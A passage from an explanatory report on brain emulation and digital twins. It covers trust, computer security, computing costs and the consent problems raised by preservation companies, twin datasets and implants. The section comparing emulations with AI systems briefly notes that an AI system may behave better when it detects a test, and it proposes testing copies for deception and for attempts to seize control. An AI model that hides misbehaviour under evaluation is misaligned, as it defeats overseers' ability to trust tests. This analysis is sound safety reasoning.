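She could also become very lonely. If a friend took ten seconds to answer a question, the wait would feel like almost 17 minutes to her. A Gizmodo report on Sandberg's concerns about emulation raises the question of whether emulations should have the right to live in real time. Safety is another reason to allow it. Long isolation harms people, and her only easy company would be other emulations. If these were copies of herself, they would share her prejudices and blind spots and might all make the same mistake.

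Finally, many people aren't trustworthy when they have great power. Many leaders seemed reasonable until nobody could remove them. Ordinary people behave well partly because they need others' help, can't hide everything, and have to live with the consequences. An emulation that could copy itself and think much faster than its critics would escape many of these limits. The original person's good character would still be some evidence, but only of how they behaved in an ordinary human life.

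### Computer security

A trustworthy copy is only as safe as the computer it runs on. A thief who broke in could steal the person's entire emulated mind, edit it until it cooperated, and run it a thousand times. Linssen and Koene imagine a virus that tortures an emulation until somebody pays a ransom.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger depends largely on computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computers' processing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal.

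Computer security also affects whether researchers should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that openness would make emulation safer if computers can be kept secure, but could make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour open research and free software because they see some arguments that security is achievable. Relying on such a tentative judgment is risky, because published methods can't be withdrawn if the judgment turns out to be wrong.

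They also think it would be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, while computers are slower, because its effects would then be more gradual. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2014, because computers have since become much more powerful and human emulation is still decades away on most estimates.

They also suggest, less firmly, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the world would then start with a larger population of emulations. This could prevent one early copy from dominating the rest. But a team that didn't understand the brain would find it very hard to tell a faithful copy from a digital sphinx, so many of those emulations might be damaged people.

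### Would an AI system be easier to trust?

The case for emulation is that it only has to be safer than the AI that companies would build instead. The two are similar in that both are programs, so developers could pause either one, record everything that happened inside it, and run it again from the same point.

| | AI system | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of past behaviour | Tests and everyday use | Decades of the original's life |
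| What developers can see inside | Everything, though they understand only part of it | Everything, though they can't yet interpret most spikes |
| Repeated testing | Cheap enough to do on a huge scale | Expensive, and possibly cruel |
| Fixing a fault | More training | Editing the brain, which makes it less like the original |

An emulation's great advantage over an AI system is that testers can ask about the original person's past, such as their childhood or a thirty-year marriage. Friends and colleagues may have seen the person under pressure. But this evidence applies to the copy only if the copy is faithful.

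AI developers have the advantage in testing. They can put a system through millions of situations, including ones in which it could cheat or cause harm, then retrain it and try again. They also know much more about how they made it. But neither kind of mind would be easy to test for honesty, because an AI system may behave better when it detects a test, and a copied person would certainly know they were being tested.

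An early emulation would therefore probably be harder to trust than a well-tested AI system, even if the person it copied was excellent. This could change if scientists came to understand the update rules and could show that copies stayed close to their originals for years. It could also change if AI systems became so good at hiding their intentions that testing them was no longer much use.

### What a convincing safety test would have to show

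Researchers could start by training some flies to avoid a smell that others like. They would then scan both groups and give the scans to modellers who didn't know which flies had been trained. Only the copies of the trained flies should avoid the smell. Each copy should then learn about a new smell, and later forget it, at the same rate as a living fly. Copies with shuffled wiring should fail these tests. These results would show that a copy could keep something an individual had learned and that its update rules worked, neither of which Eon's demonstration could show.

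The next step would be to test mice over several months. A scanned mouse can't live on for comparison, but its genetically identical siblings could show how much a normal mouse changes in that time. The researchers would need to look for changes in fear, aggression and care for young as well as in memory.

A copy of a person would have to match the original much better than it matched anyone else, on private memories and on responses that nobody had used to build it, and it would have to keep matching over time. Since becoming software would itself be a shock, testers could compare the copy's changes with those of living people who have gone through a great upheaval, such as sudden paralysis. If the copy changed much more than they did, or in stranger ways, the team should suspect a fault in its update rules.

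Even then, testers would have shown only that the copy was faithful. To show that it was safe, they would have to run it at the speed and with the powers it would have in real use, give it believable chances to deceive them or seize more control, and repeat these tests after every significant edit. An outside team should also try to steal the copy or alter it without anyone noticing. If the copy passed all of these tests, it would deserve about as much trust as the original person, so the developers would still need a good reason to give that person so much power.

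## How much computing a copied person needs

Copying a person involves two one-off costs for each person, scanning the brain and turning the scan into a map, and an hourly cost for running the copy. Each further copy of the same person adds the same hourly cost. Estimates of that cost range from about $30 to about $90,000, mostly because nobody knows how much of the brain's detail a copy could do without.

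### Scanning the brain

To trace the thinnest nerve fibres, researchers need images in which each point covers about 10 nanometres, or a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre. At that resolution, one cubic millimetre of brain contains a million billion points. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 and, allowing for downtime, capture up to 200 million points a second. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of them would need about four years to scan a mouse brain, which is 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large:

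80 × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that imaging a human brain would cost around $100 billion. That is probably too low. According to Schons's essay for Asimov Press, the Wellcome Trust expected the imaging of one mouse brain to cost $200 million to $300 million. Scaling that up 2,400 times for a human brain gives $480 billion to $720 billion. The memo's figure would require microscopes that cost about $1 million each, near the bottom of the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give.

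Expansion microscopy could be far cheaper, because it swells the tissue enough for light microscopes to image it. In 2025 a team using a method called LICONN imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours on a standard microscope. At that speed a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, far more than with electron microscopy. Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, captures points 56 times as fast, but not sharply enough to trace every connection. If engineers could combine its speed with LICONN's sharpness, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in a year would then take 16,000 microscopes, costing $4 billion at $250,000 each.

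Nobody has built that combination yet. The project would also need 1,000 to 2,000 people to prepare 1.2 million blocks of tissue, though their pay would be a small part of the total cost. A bigger risk is that the team may need three or four rounds of staining to identify the receptors at each synapse, and might have to image the whole brain again for each round.

Past costs provide another check. Mapping the roundworm cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986, and recent work on larval zebrafish has brought this down to about $100. Zanichelli and colleagues project about $1 by 2030. For a human brain, $100 per neuron comes to $8.6 trillion and $1 per neuron to $86 billion. These figures cover tracing and correction as well as scanning, while the $4 billion scan, at about five cents per neuron, does not include tracing. The trend comes mostly from small animals, and mammals' neurons are larger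 and harder to trace.

### Turning the scan into a map

The raw images of one human brain would fill between one and three zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The world's digital storage totaled an estimated 16 zettabytes in 2025. Software can already shrink brain images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing. With 100-fold compression, the memo's author estimates that cloud storage would cost about $2.4 billion a year, or that a project could buy its own equipment for $100 million to $500 million.

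Checking the traced neurons would cost more. In the largest human sample, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. For a whole brain:

3.5 hours × 86 billion neurons ≈ 300 billion hours

Outsourced proofreaders are paid $10 an hour, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so this would cost $3 trillion. Google's PATHFINDER software reportedly makes proofreading 84 times as fast on high-quality images. That would cut the cost to about $36 billion, still nine times that of the microscopes in the cheap scan. But the tools are improving quickly, and proofreading could become very cheap if AI could do nearly all of it.

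The finished map takes up roughly a millionth as much storage as the raw images. The memo allows 100 bits to describe each synapse, including what it connects and how strong it is. For 170 trillion synapses, that comes to about two petabytes (2,000 terabytes).

A copy that could learn would also need the brain's update rules. Most of what scientists discovered about these rules would probably apply to everyone they copied later, so the cost of the research would be shared across many copies. That cost is very uncertain because nobody knows how many experiments the research would take. The memo's author estimates about $100 million for a million experiments on lab-grown neurons and $5 billion to $10 billion for a hundred million.

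### The arithmetic of a detailed copy

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain would take 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulation is. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding two numbers.

Zanichelli and colleagues analyse a moderately detailed model near the lower end of this range. It divides each neuron into five connected compartments and calculates how electric charge flows through them. Its synapses grow briefly stronger or weaker with use but can't form lasting memories, so this is a frozen emulation. The program updates everything 10,000 times per simulated second:

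| | Number | Operations a second for each | Total operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 3.45 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Synapses | 170 trillion | 80,000 | 1.36 × 10¹⁹ |
| Whole brain | – | – | about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do 67 trillion ordinary operations a second:

1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (67 × 10¹²) ≈ 209,000 chips

An H100 runs AI models up to 15 times faster than this because it has special circuits for multiplying large grids of numbers. According to the memo, a brain emulation can't use these circuits because the brain's wiring is irregular. Zanichelli and colleagues used the faster speed when they compared a human emulation with the largest AI clusters, so their comparison probably makes emulation look too easy.

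However, nearly all of this program's computation is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so almost every time the program updates a synapse, no spike has arrived there since the last update. A better program would update each synapse only when a spike arrived, using about 100 operations to calculate how the synapse had changed in the meantime. With one spike a second, each synapse would need 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

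The neurons themselves still need constant updates, so the total falls only to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷, or 44 times less than before. Chips would also lose time passing spikes to one another, and the memo's author expects a real saving of between 10 and 50 times. Learning then roughly doubles the arithmetic, while less precise numbers roughly halve the time it takes. With a middling saving of about 25 times, a copy that can learn needs about 10,000 chips for its arithmetic. (The memo's appendix gives 5,000, but it appears to count the benefit of less precise numbers twice.)

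### Why memory sets the limit

Skipping idle synapses saves arithmetic but hardly any memory, because the chips must store every synapse in case a spike arrives. The memo's author estimates that this takes three to five petabytes for a copy that can learn. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory:

3 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 37,500 chips

5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 62,500 chips

Yet the memo's range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with a central estimate of 20,000. Appendix A.6 accounts for the difference by assuming that developers can prune (delete) the weakest 50% to 90% of the synapses. Moderate pruning reduces the memory needed to about two petabytes, and aggressive pruning to about one. Only the top of the range keeps every synapse, compressed into 3.5 petabytes, which requires nearly 44,000 chips before rounding.

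The author acknowledges that nobody has validated pruning in a detailed brain simulation. Treating it as harmless is a big assumption for a copy of a particular person, because some faint memories may depend on weak synapses, and some weak synapses might have grown strong with more experience. Until someone shows that a pruned brain keeps its memories and still learns normally, 44,000 chips is a better estimate than 20,000.

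Even that figure may be too low. It assumes 170 trillion synapses, but Zanichelli and colleagues give 164 trillion for the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) alone, and 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. A copy with 1,000 trillion synapses would need nearly 260,000 chips.

Newer chips have more memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so about 12,000 of them could hold the same 3.5 petabytes. But memory capacity has grown more slowly than computing speed. From Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 to El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, speed rose about 42,400-fold and memory only 540-fold. The cost of running a copy will therefore probably fall more slowly than the cost of computing in general.

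### What an hour would cost

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour. At the memo's central estimate of 20,000 chips, running a copy would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year if it ran continuously. A copy that kept all its synapses would cost $88,000 an hour, or about $770 million a year.

Running the copy faster than a living brain would spread this cost over more hours of thinking, but its speed is limited. Each step of the simulation covers a ten-thousandth of a second of brain time, and all the chips have to finish it before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, the calculations for the neurons alone take about 11 millionths of a second per step, so the copy could run at about five times human speed but not at ten. At a hundred times human speed, each step would have to finish in a millionth of a second, which is about as long as a message takes to travel from one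 chip to another and back. The very fast copies that both supporters and critics of emulation imagine would need different hardware or a much simpler model.

At one to five times human speed, an hour of the copy's own experience would cost $8,000 to $40,000. *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, gives a somewhat lower estimate of $5,306, but its range is about $90 to $236,000, and only 41 people have made forecasts.

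At the memo's figure of $200 an hour for a senior professional, running the copy would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the original. A leading AI model can write a 2,000-word document for less than ten cents, while a copy that spent three hours on it at normal speed would cost $120,000. The copy's 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of that model at once. At these prices, it would make sense to run a copy only for work that had to come from that particular person.

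A digital twin costs very little to run compared with an emulation. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. The average interview in the Stanford study was about 6,500 words, or roughly 10,000 tokens. Even at $30 per million tokens, the top of the price range in the memo, a language model could read the interview and answer a question for about 30 cents. If each of the 400,000 twins that CVS used had an interview that long, asking them all one question would cost about $120,000, the same as running one emulation for three hours.

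### Could a copy run on a handful of chips?

Carlsmith's central estimate in Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is 10¹⁵ operations a second, 14,000 times less than the detailed model needs before any shortcuts. One way to make such an estimate is to multiply the number of spikes that pass through synapses each second by the operations each spike requires. With 170 trillion synapses and one spike a second at each, about six operations per spike gives 10¹⁵. The detailed model needs about 100 operations per spike, plus far more for the inner workings of its neurons.

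*How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps* gives the same figure as earlier researchers' best estimate, and compares it to the computing power of a single H100, a high-end graphics chip from 2023. It notes that the true number could be much higher if a lot of the brain's computing happens inside synapses and neurons. The one-chip estimate is also optimistic because it assumes the top speed that H100s reach on AI work. At the slower speed they would reach on irregular wiring, a copy would need about 15 chips and cost $30 an hour to run, much less than hiring a senior professional.

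But Carlsmith estimated the computing needed to match the brain's abilities, not to reproduce a particular person. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes of memory, less than a thousandth of the space needed just to list that person's synapses. To reach the low case, developers would have to discard more than 99.9% of the synapse map and still reproduce the same person.

The most likely way to attempt this is distillation, training a small neural network to imitate a full emulation. If the brain divides neatly into regions, developers could train a separate network to reproduce each region's spikes, which might be fairly quick. If they could train only on what the emulation said and did, the networks would have much less information to learn from.

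The memo's author thinks distillation could probably capture the next few seconds of someone's behaviour at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident that it could capture how their memories and beliefs change over months or years. To learn these changes, the small network might need examples from a full emulation that had lived through those years. One year of examples would cost about $350 million at normal speed, or $70 million at five times normal speed. But the examples would show how the person responded to only one course of events, and might never include a memory that surfaces once in ten years.

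A network trained only on a person's outward behaviour would be closer to a digital twin built from interviews, though far more expensive to make. It would no longer be an emulation.

### Simulations so far

In 2021 a Japanese team simulated a network the size of the human cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. That network and the Fudan team's later one were both much simpler than the model behind the memo's estimate:

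| | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed compared with a living brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes of the K supercomputer | 1/578 |
| Fudan (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | 1/65 to 1/119 |
| The memo's central estimate | 86 billion | roughly 85 trillion after pruning | 20,000 H100s | 1 to 5 times |

The Fudan model simulated about five minutes of brain activity, which would have taken around ten hours at its slowest speed. For the memo's estimate to hold even at normal human speed, each chip would have to hold about a quarter more synapses than a Fudan chip did and simulate them 65 to 119 times as fast. Some of that improvement should be easy, because the Fudan chips had only 16 gigabytes of memory each and their simulated neurons fired 7 to 30 times a second, compared with about once a second in the memo's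 estimate. But the memo's neurons are also more complicated, and nobody has yet run anything like them at this scale in real time.

Some engineers are building chips that compute only when a spike arrives. Intel's Hala Point system, which uses such chips, can hold 1.15 billion neurons, enough for 16 mouse brains, but its 128 billion synapses are little more than half the number in one mouse brain. Neuron counts alone can therefore make brain simulations sound more advanced than they are.

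### How many copies the world's chips could run

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* draws on a forecast that the world's AI computing would grow from about 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. This isn't an ideal unit for copies, because they depend more on memory than on arithmetic, but it gives a rough idea:

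| | Every synapse kept | Memo's central estimate | Low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s per copy | 44,000 | 20,000 | 15 |
| Cost per hour | $88,000 | $40,000 | $30 |
| Cost per year | $770 million | $350 million | $260,000 |
| Copies on a cluster of 100,000 H100s | 2 | 5 | 6,700 |
| Copies on 1% of the world's AI computing, end of 2026 | 9 | 20 | 27,000 |
| Copies on all of it | 900 | 2,000 | 2.7 million |

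Colossus, the data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI, originally had 100,000 H100 chips. Larger clusters now exist, but even several times as many chips would run only a few dozen copies at the memo's central estimate. El Capitan, with 5.4 petabytes of memory, could hold one copy with all its synapses.

AI companies would have to give up a lot of other business to run even a few hundred detailed copies. If the low estimate of computing needs is right, a medium-sized company could afford a department of them, which would greatly affect who gained power from the technology.

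### Measurements that would narrow the range

Researchers could carry out one of the most useful tests now, without scanning anybody. According to the memo, the biggest unknown is how much time thousands of chips would lose by sending spikes to one another, since the published tests of this kind of program cover only single chips. A team could fill 20,000 H100s with randomly connected model neurons, make them fire at realistic rates, and time the result. Renting the chips would cost about $40,000 an hour. A better count of the synapses in every part of the human brain would also help, because the memory needed is proportional to the number of synapses.

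The required level of detail is harder to settle. An emulation of a fly's brain fits on a single chip, so once scientists have one that learns as a real fly does, they could simplify its neurons step by step until its behaviour changed. This test would be worth a lot of effort, because a model with several compartments per neuron needs about 100 times as much arithmetic as one that treats each neuron as a single point. They would have to repeat the test in mice, because mammals' neurons may depend more on their complicated shapes. Computing power wouldn't be the obstacle, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse emulation needs up to 10¹⁶ operations a second, which about 150 H100s could perform for about $300 an hour.

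Researchers could also test pruning properly on an emulated mouse. They could delete the weakest 10%, 50% and 90% of its synapses in separate copies, then check over several weeks what each copy remembered and how well it learned. If the copy that lost 90% behaved like the unpruned one, the memo's lowest figure of 10,000 chips would look realistic.

Researchers could test the low estimate by distilling the mouse emulation into a small network and giving both the same new experiences for several months. To pass, the network would have to change in the same ways as the full emulation, including in situations its training had not covered.

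To check the $4 billion estimate for scanning, engineers would need to build the faster expansion microscope and try it on one cubic millimetre of human brain. The scan should take about five days at the speed the estimate assumes. They could then scan a small part of the same sample with an electron microscope and count the connections that the cheaper expansion method had missed.

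## What a living person can consent to

Making a copy of someone starts with a living person who agrees to provide their brain, interviews or ongoing recordings. Medicine has rules for when such consent is valid. In 1947 the American judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg set out ten principles for experiments on people, and later codes, such as the Declaration of Helsinki, built on them. The person must understand the purpose, risks and alternatives, and have capacity, meaning the ability to weigh that information and reach a decision. They must also be free from pressure and free to withdraw.

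Someone having a hip replaced can usually meet these conditions. They are much harder to meet when nobody can say what a company will do with the result, or when a person never learns that a copy of them exists.

### Scanning a living brain

Destructive scanning would kill a living person, so whether anyone could lawfully agree to it depends on how the law classifies it.

Scanning a living person's brain by a method that kills them doesn't fit American laws on assisted dying, which require patients to take the drugs themselves. A technician who pumped fixative into a sleeping patient would be killing the patient, and consent is generally no defence to homicide. Doctors in Canada, Spain and the Netherlands may inject the drugs, but surgeons who recover organs after an assisted death still wait until a doctor has declared the donor dead. Starting a scan earlier would break that rule for a much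 less certain benefit than saving another patient's life.

Calling a fatal procedure research doesn't justify it. The fifth principle of the Nuremberg Code forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill the subject. It leaves a possible exception for doctors who experiment on themselves, but that doesn't cover a paying customer.

Body donation has the easiest requirements to meet, since the donor mainly has to sign a document, but it applies only after death. American federal research rules protect only living people, so an ethics board may have no duty to review what a company does with a donated body.

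Some supporters of brain preservation would change the definition of death. *Defining Death*, a web page that sets out their view, suggests that people die only when the information they value in their brain is lost for good. A scan that captured all of that information would then merely pause a life. But nobody could be sure beforehand that a scan would capture everything, and a bad scan would kill the person even under the new definition.

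The healthy "early adopters" whom Eon hopes to attract have no obvious legal way to be preserved. Cryonics Archive's *Options for Elective Cryopreservation* points out that stopping one's own heart for preservation legally counts as suicide. A suicide normally leads to an autopsy, which would badly damage the brain.

### What Nectome offered in 2018 and offers now

Nectome first planned to connect terminally ill people to a heart-lung machine and pump in its chemicals while they were alive under general anaesthetic. The company had consulted lawyers and believed that California's assisted-dying law would allow this. One of its founders told MIT Technology Review that the product was "100 percent fatal" and that "product-market fit is people believing that it works", a standard a company can meet even if its product does not work.

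Kenneth Hayworth, whose foundation had just given Nectome's method a prize, worried that the company might seem to be enticing people to commit suicide. He thought it might already have crossed a line by taking deposits. *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018) reports that within weeks the MIT Media Lab ended its work with Nectome, which had by then collected more than $200,000.

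Nectome now waits for legal death. A member of its staff explains why alongside Song's post *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026). Technicians can connect an unconscious animal to the pumps before its heart stops, but no law lets them do that to a person, even one who is dying and agrees to it. Harms describes what a client in Oregon would do instead:

1. The client finds a doctor who expects them to die within six months and asks that doctor for life-ending drugs. A second, independent doctor has to agree.
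2. The client signs a written request in front of witnesses, then repeats the spoken request at least 15 days after the first one.
3. At Nectome's centre, the client signs over rights to their body and answers questions about their wishes.
4. The client mixes and drinks the drugs, and a nurse practitioner declares them dead, perhaps 50 minutes later.
5. Nectome's team starts surgery immediately.

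The last step has to be done quickly. In Nectome's pig experiments, brains kept their fine structure when the process began within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, and broke down visibly when it began closer to 18, according to Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026).

Compassion & Choices (2026), which campaigns for assisted dying, counts 13 states that allow it, plus Washington, D.C. About a third of Americans live in these places. Oregon suits Nectome because it also accepts nonresidents. It dropped its residency rule in 2023, two months after Vermont did, as The Hospitalist reported.

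One law therefore governs the client's death, and another governs the transfer of the client's body to Nectome. *Huge leap for brain preservation* (Prisco, 2026) reproduces a New Scientist article in which Borys Wróbel, the company's chief scientist, says that clients "would need to donate their brain and body for scientific research". Neither law deals with the chance of coming back, which is what the client is paying for.

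Oregon law protects the decision to die fairly well. Doctors must explain the prognosis and alternatives such as hospice care, and patients can change their minds until they drink the drugs. But no independent party has to check that the client understands preservation. Nectome, which needs customers, does that itself in an interview. Harms estimates that the company would have to preserve about 11 people a year at full price to break even.

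Preservation also gives people a new reason to die early. Harms thinks about three-quarters of Americans could qualify for assisted dying if they were willing to "shop around for pessimistic doctors". That may be good advice for someone who wants to be preserved, but following it would defeat the purpose of the six-month rule. The rule is also likely to exclude people with Alzheimer's disease, who usually have the capacity to consent years before death but have lost it by their last six months.

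Someone other than the person being preserved may buy the service. Nectome sells preservations that customers can transfer, so a daughter could pay $100,000 in advance and then hope her dying father agrees. Oregon makes it a serious crime to pressure someone into requesting life-ending drugs, and its statute voids any contract term that would affect whether a person can make or withdraw the request. Nobody seems to have tested how these rules apply to a service available only to people who die by taking those drugs.

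One of Nectome's offers gives clients a financial reason not to hurry. The $20,000 cards that Harms bought started with a 10% discount that grows by 9 percentage points each year, so they cover the full price only after ten years. At the list price of $250,000, a client who used one after three years would still owe $157,500.

### What clients hear about the odds

Nectome acknowledges that nobody can revive a preserved person, but it is much more confident about preservation itself. *Less Dead* states that the company has enough evidence to say it preserves "all the information that would be needed for revival".

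That evidence comes from animals. Song's best human result so far is the brain of a 46-year-old man with ALS, which she began preserving about 90 minutes after his death. Some regions didn't absorb the chemicals, and Hayworth judged that nobody could trace the connections even in a better-preserved region. Song deserves credit for publishing the image. She argues that the twelve-minute limit solves the problem, but when Harms visited in March 2026, Nectome had not yet carried out the full procedure on a client. The pigs it had tested were young and healthy, and as far as Harms knew, none had died from swallowing the drugs that people in Oregon take to end their lives.

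Harms wants the company to succeed, but he estimates a 45% chance that full preservation will be impossible in at least a quarter of cases, and a 75% chance that many early clients will lose significant parts of their brains. A fair consent form would include estimates like these.

Supporters can also cite surveys of experts. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) surveyed 334 American doctors in October 2025 through Sermo, an online network that pays its members to answer surveys. The doctors considered an imaginary patient whose scans and biopsies had already shown a brain intact down to its synapses. They gave a median probability of 25.5% that enough memory and personality would remain for revival to be technically possible, even in the distant future. This is not an estimate of the chance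 that the patient would be revived. When asked more simply whether preservation could plausibly lead to revival, 28% of the doctors found it plausible and 47% implausible.

The sample wasn't random and excluded doctors in two states. Of the three researchers, Kendziorra runs a preservation company and McKenzie works for another provider. *What are memories made of?*, an earlier survey by the same team (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie), asked neuroscientists about the physical basis of memory. *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial* reports 312 participants, whose median estimate for a brain preserved under ideal conditions was 40%.

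A client would have to combine such a figure with several others. Suppose someone accepts the doctors' 25.5%, then guesses that there is an even chance that their own brain will reach that ideal condition, and an even chance that somebody will later be able and willing to revive them:

0.255 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

A dying person could reasonably take a 6% chance. Their consent would be much weaker if they thought they were buying a near certainty.

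A person considering consent would also need to decide whether an emulation would be them. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival about this question. Of the 46 invited, 22 responded. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards thinking that an ideal emulation would be genuine revival, five leaned against the idea or firmly rejected it, and one was unsure.

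This is very weak evidence about what experts in general believe. The researchers recruited respondents from conference speakers and their own contacts, many of whom had careers or money at stake, and Wróbel co-wrote the paper. The most popular answer also included both people who "mostly" expected revival and those who "fully" expected it. Philosophers are more evenly divided about a similar case, in which a machine destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. In a survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40% said the traveller dies and 35% said the traveller survives.

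### Signing once for uses nobody can describe

A person who agrees to preservation today may be agreeing to something that happens in a hundred years, under owners who haven't been born. Biobanks, which store samples for future research, face a milder version of this problem. Between 2006 and 2010, half a million volunteers gave UK Biobank blood and access to their health records for studies that nobody had yet planned. They gave broad consent, which means they agreed to a type of research and a system of supervision instead of a particular experiment. They can withdraw at any time and have the biobank stop using their data, although it can't undo finished studies.

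Even blood samples can cause bitter disputes. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood in the 1990s for what they understood to be diabetes research. Scientists also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations, and some findings contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. Arizona State University paid $700,000 in 2010 to settle the case.

Ownership of a person's data can also change. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the DNA data of about 15 million customers was among its most valuable assets. Living customers could at least ask the company to delete theirs.

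A preserved person can't express wishes, so Nectome records clients' wishes in advance. If the company is about to lose custody of them, clients can choose to be cremated or to have it try to keep them preserved under someone else's control. They can also refuse uploading for a century, or until a thousand people have tried it and liked it. This is more careful than most broad consent, but its value depends on how well people carry out the instructions. Harms thinks that, if AI doesn't transform the world first, Nectome has about a 40% chance of collapsing over the next fifty years.

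Clients would be safer with an independent representative who had the legal power to refuse new uses, and with a rule binding any new owner of the body to the limits the client set. Even then, clients could consent only for themselves, and an emulation might object to a use that its original had approved.

### The people behind the digital twins

Participants in the Stanford twin study agreed only to academic use. Much less is public about what people agreed to when Simile uses their data commercially. The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins*, a reprint of a New York Times report, and Gizmodo's *An AI Company Apparently Inspired by ‘the Sims’* describe where Simile gets this data, which includes records of what people do and buy. Neither mentions what these people, including the 400,000 behind the CVS twins, agreed to or whether they can withdraw. Those 400,000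 people may not know that they have twins.

People who filled in a survey may have accepted a privacy policy, and its wording might cover what CVS did. That would still be weak consent, because answering a question is different from letting a program answer new ones in your place. A woman can skip a question about her drinking or hang up, but her digital twin will answer whatever a client asks. Gizmodo quotes Narasimhan of CVS praising this feature: "There's no fatigue." Since a model can infer much that a person never said, the twin's answers may also reveal something she had chosen to keep private, or give a false account of it.

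The harm to any one CVS customer is probably small, because CVS is interested in averages. A detailed twin of a named person is more worrying. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) warns of harm to people's privacy and reputations and calls for proper monitoring and consent. Three of Simile's founders co-wrote it. Simile could meet the brief's standard by publishing its agreements and showing people how to leave.

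Whether a person can easily withdraw depends on the twin's design. If the twin is a transcript that an ordinary language model reads, the company can delete the twin by deleting the transcript. But if the company has also trained its model on the person's data, traces remain, and no reliable method exists for removing them without retraining the model.

A company could also build a twin from posts, purchases or old emails without the person's knowledge. European law usually requires the company to tell the person. American rules are looser. Health privacy law, for example, generally allows companies to use medical records without asking patients once identifying details are removed. Hundreds of survey answers helped little in the Columbia tests, so a secret twin would probably be a poor likeness, but a landlord or employer who consulted it might not know that.

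### Twins of employees and the dead

Employers already hold years of messages, documents and recorded meetings, which would be ample material for a digital twin of a departing colleague. Even if the employer asks first, a worker who needs the job can hardly refuse. European regulators therefore doubt that employees can freely consent to most uses of their data by an employer, so employers normally need another legal ground.

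After their 2023 strike, American film actors won an agreement that studios would obtain consent before making an actor's digital replica and give a reasonably specific description of its intended use. Actors had a strong union and faces that audiences would pay to see, but an accountant whose firm wants to emulate her judgment after she leaves may have neither.

People can consent to being emulated after death only while they are alive. In 2020 a Canadian man, Joshua Barbeau, used samples of his late fiancée's messages to make a chatbot that wrote like her. In 2025 an Arizona judge watched an AI likeness of a shooting victim forgive his killer in words written by the victim's sister. Barbeau and the sister both acted out of love, but forgiving a killer is a very personal decision, and the victim never made it.

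A sensible default would let close relatives make a private twin unless the person had objected. Selling the twin, or presenting it as speaking for the person, would require permission the person gave while alive.

### Implants and the companies that make them

People in implant trials have better protection than most of the people described so far. An ethics board reviews the study, researchers have to explain the risks, and participants can withdraw. But removing the device requires more brain surgery, and in trials regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, sponsors have to keep the data they collected before a participant left.

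Pressure will be a bigger concern if healthy people start getting implants. Since 2006, Wisconsin has banned anyone from requiring another person to have a microchip implanted, and several states have similar laws. Some of these cover only devices that identify people, so they might not apply to a brain implant. None would help a trader or programmer who felt forced to get an implant because her rivals had chosen to, and who might lose her career if she refused.

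Abandonment by a manufacturer has already hurt people with implants. More than 350 blind people received the Argus II, a retinal implant from the American company Second Sight that gave them a crude form of vision. The company stopped supporting it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that users could not get repairs or replacement parts. By then, Second Sight had also implanted a newer device, Orion, in the brains of six volunteers.

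Losing an implant that works can be just as bad. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had a NeuroVista implant that warned her of seizures, and she came to feel that it was part of her. When the company ran out of money, she and her husband tried to buy the device, but surgeons removed it against her wishes.

A consent form can warn patients that an implant's maker may go out of business, but the warning won't keep the implant working. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, sponsors must arrange, before a trial begins, for participants to keep receiving treatment that has helped them. For brain implants, this should mean setting aside money, protected from creditors, for years of support and for removal. Makers should also deposit their designs and software with someone who could take over repairs. Investors may dislike the cost, but without these arrangements patients would bear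 it.

### What the law covers in late 2026

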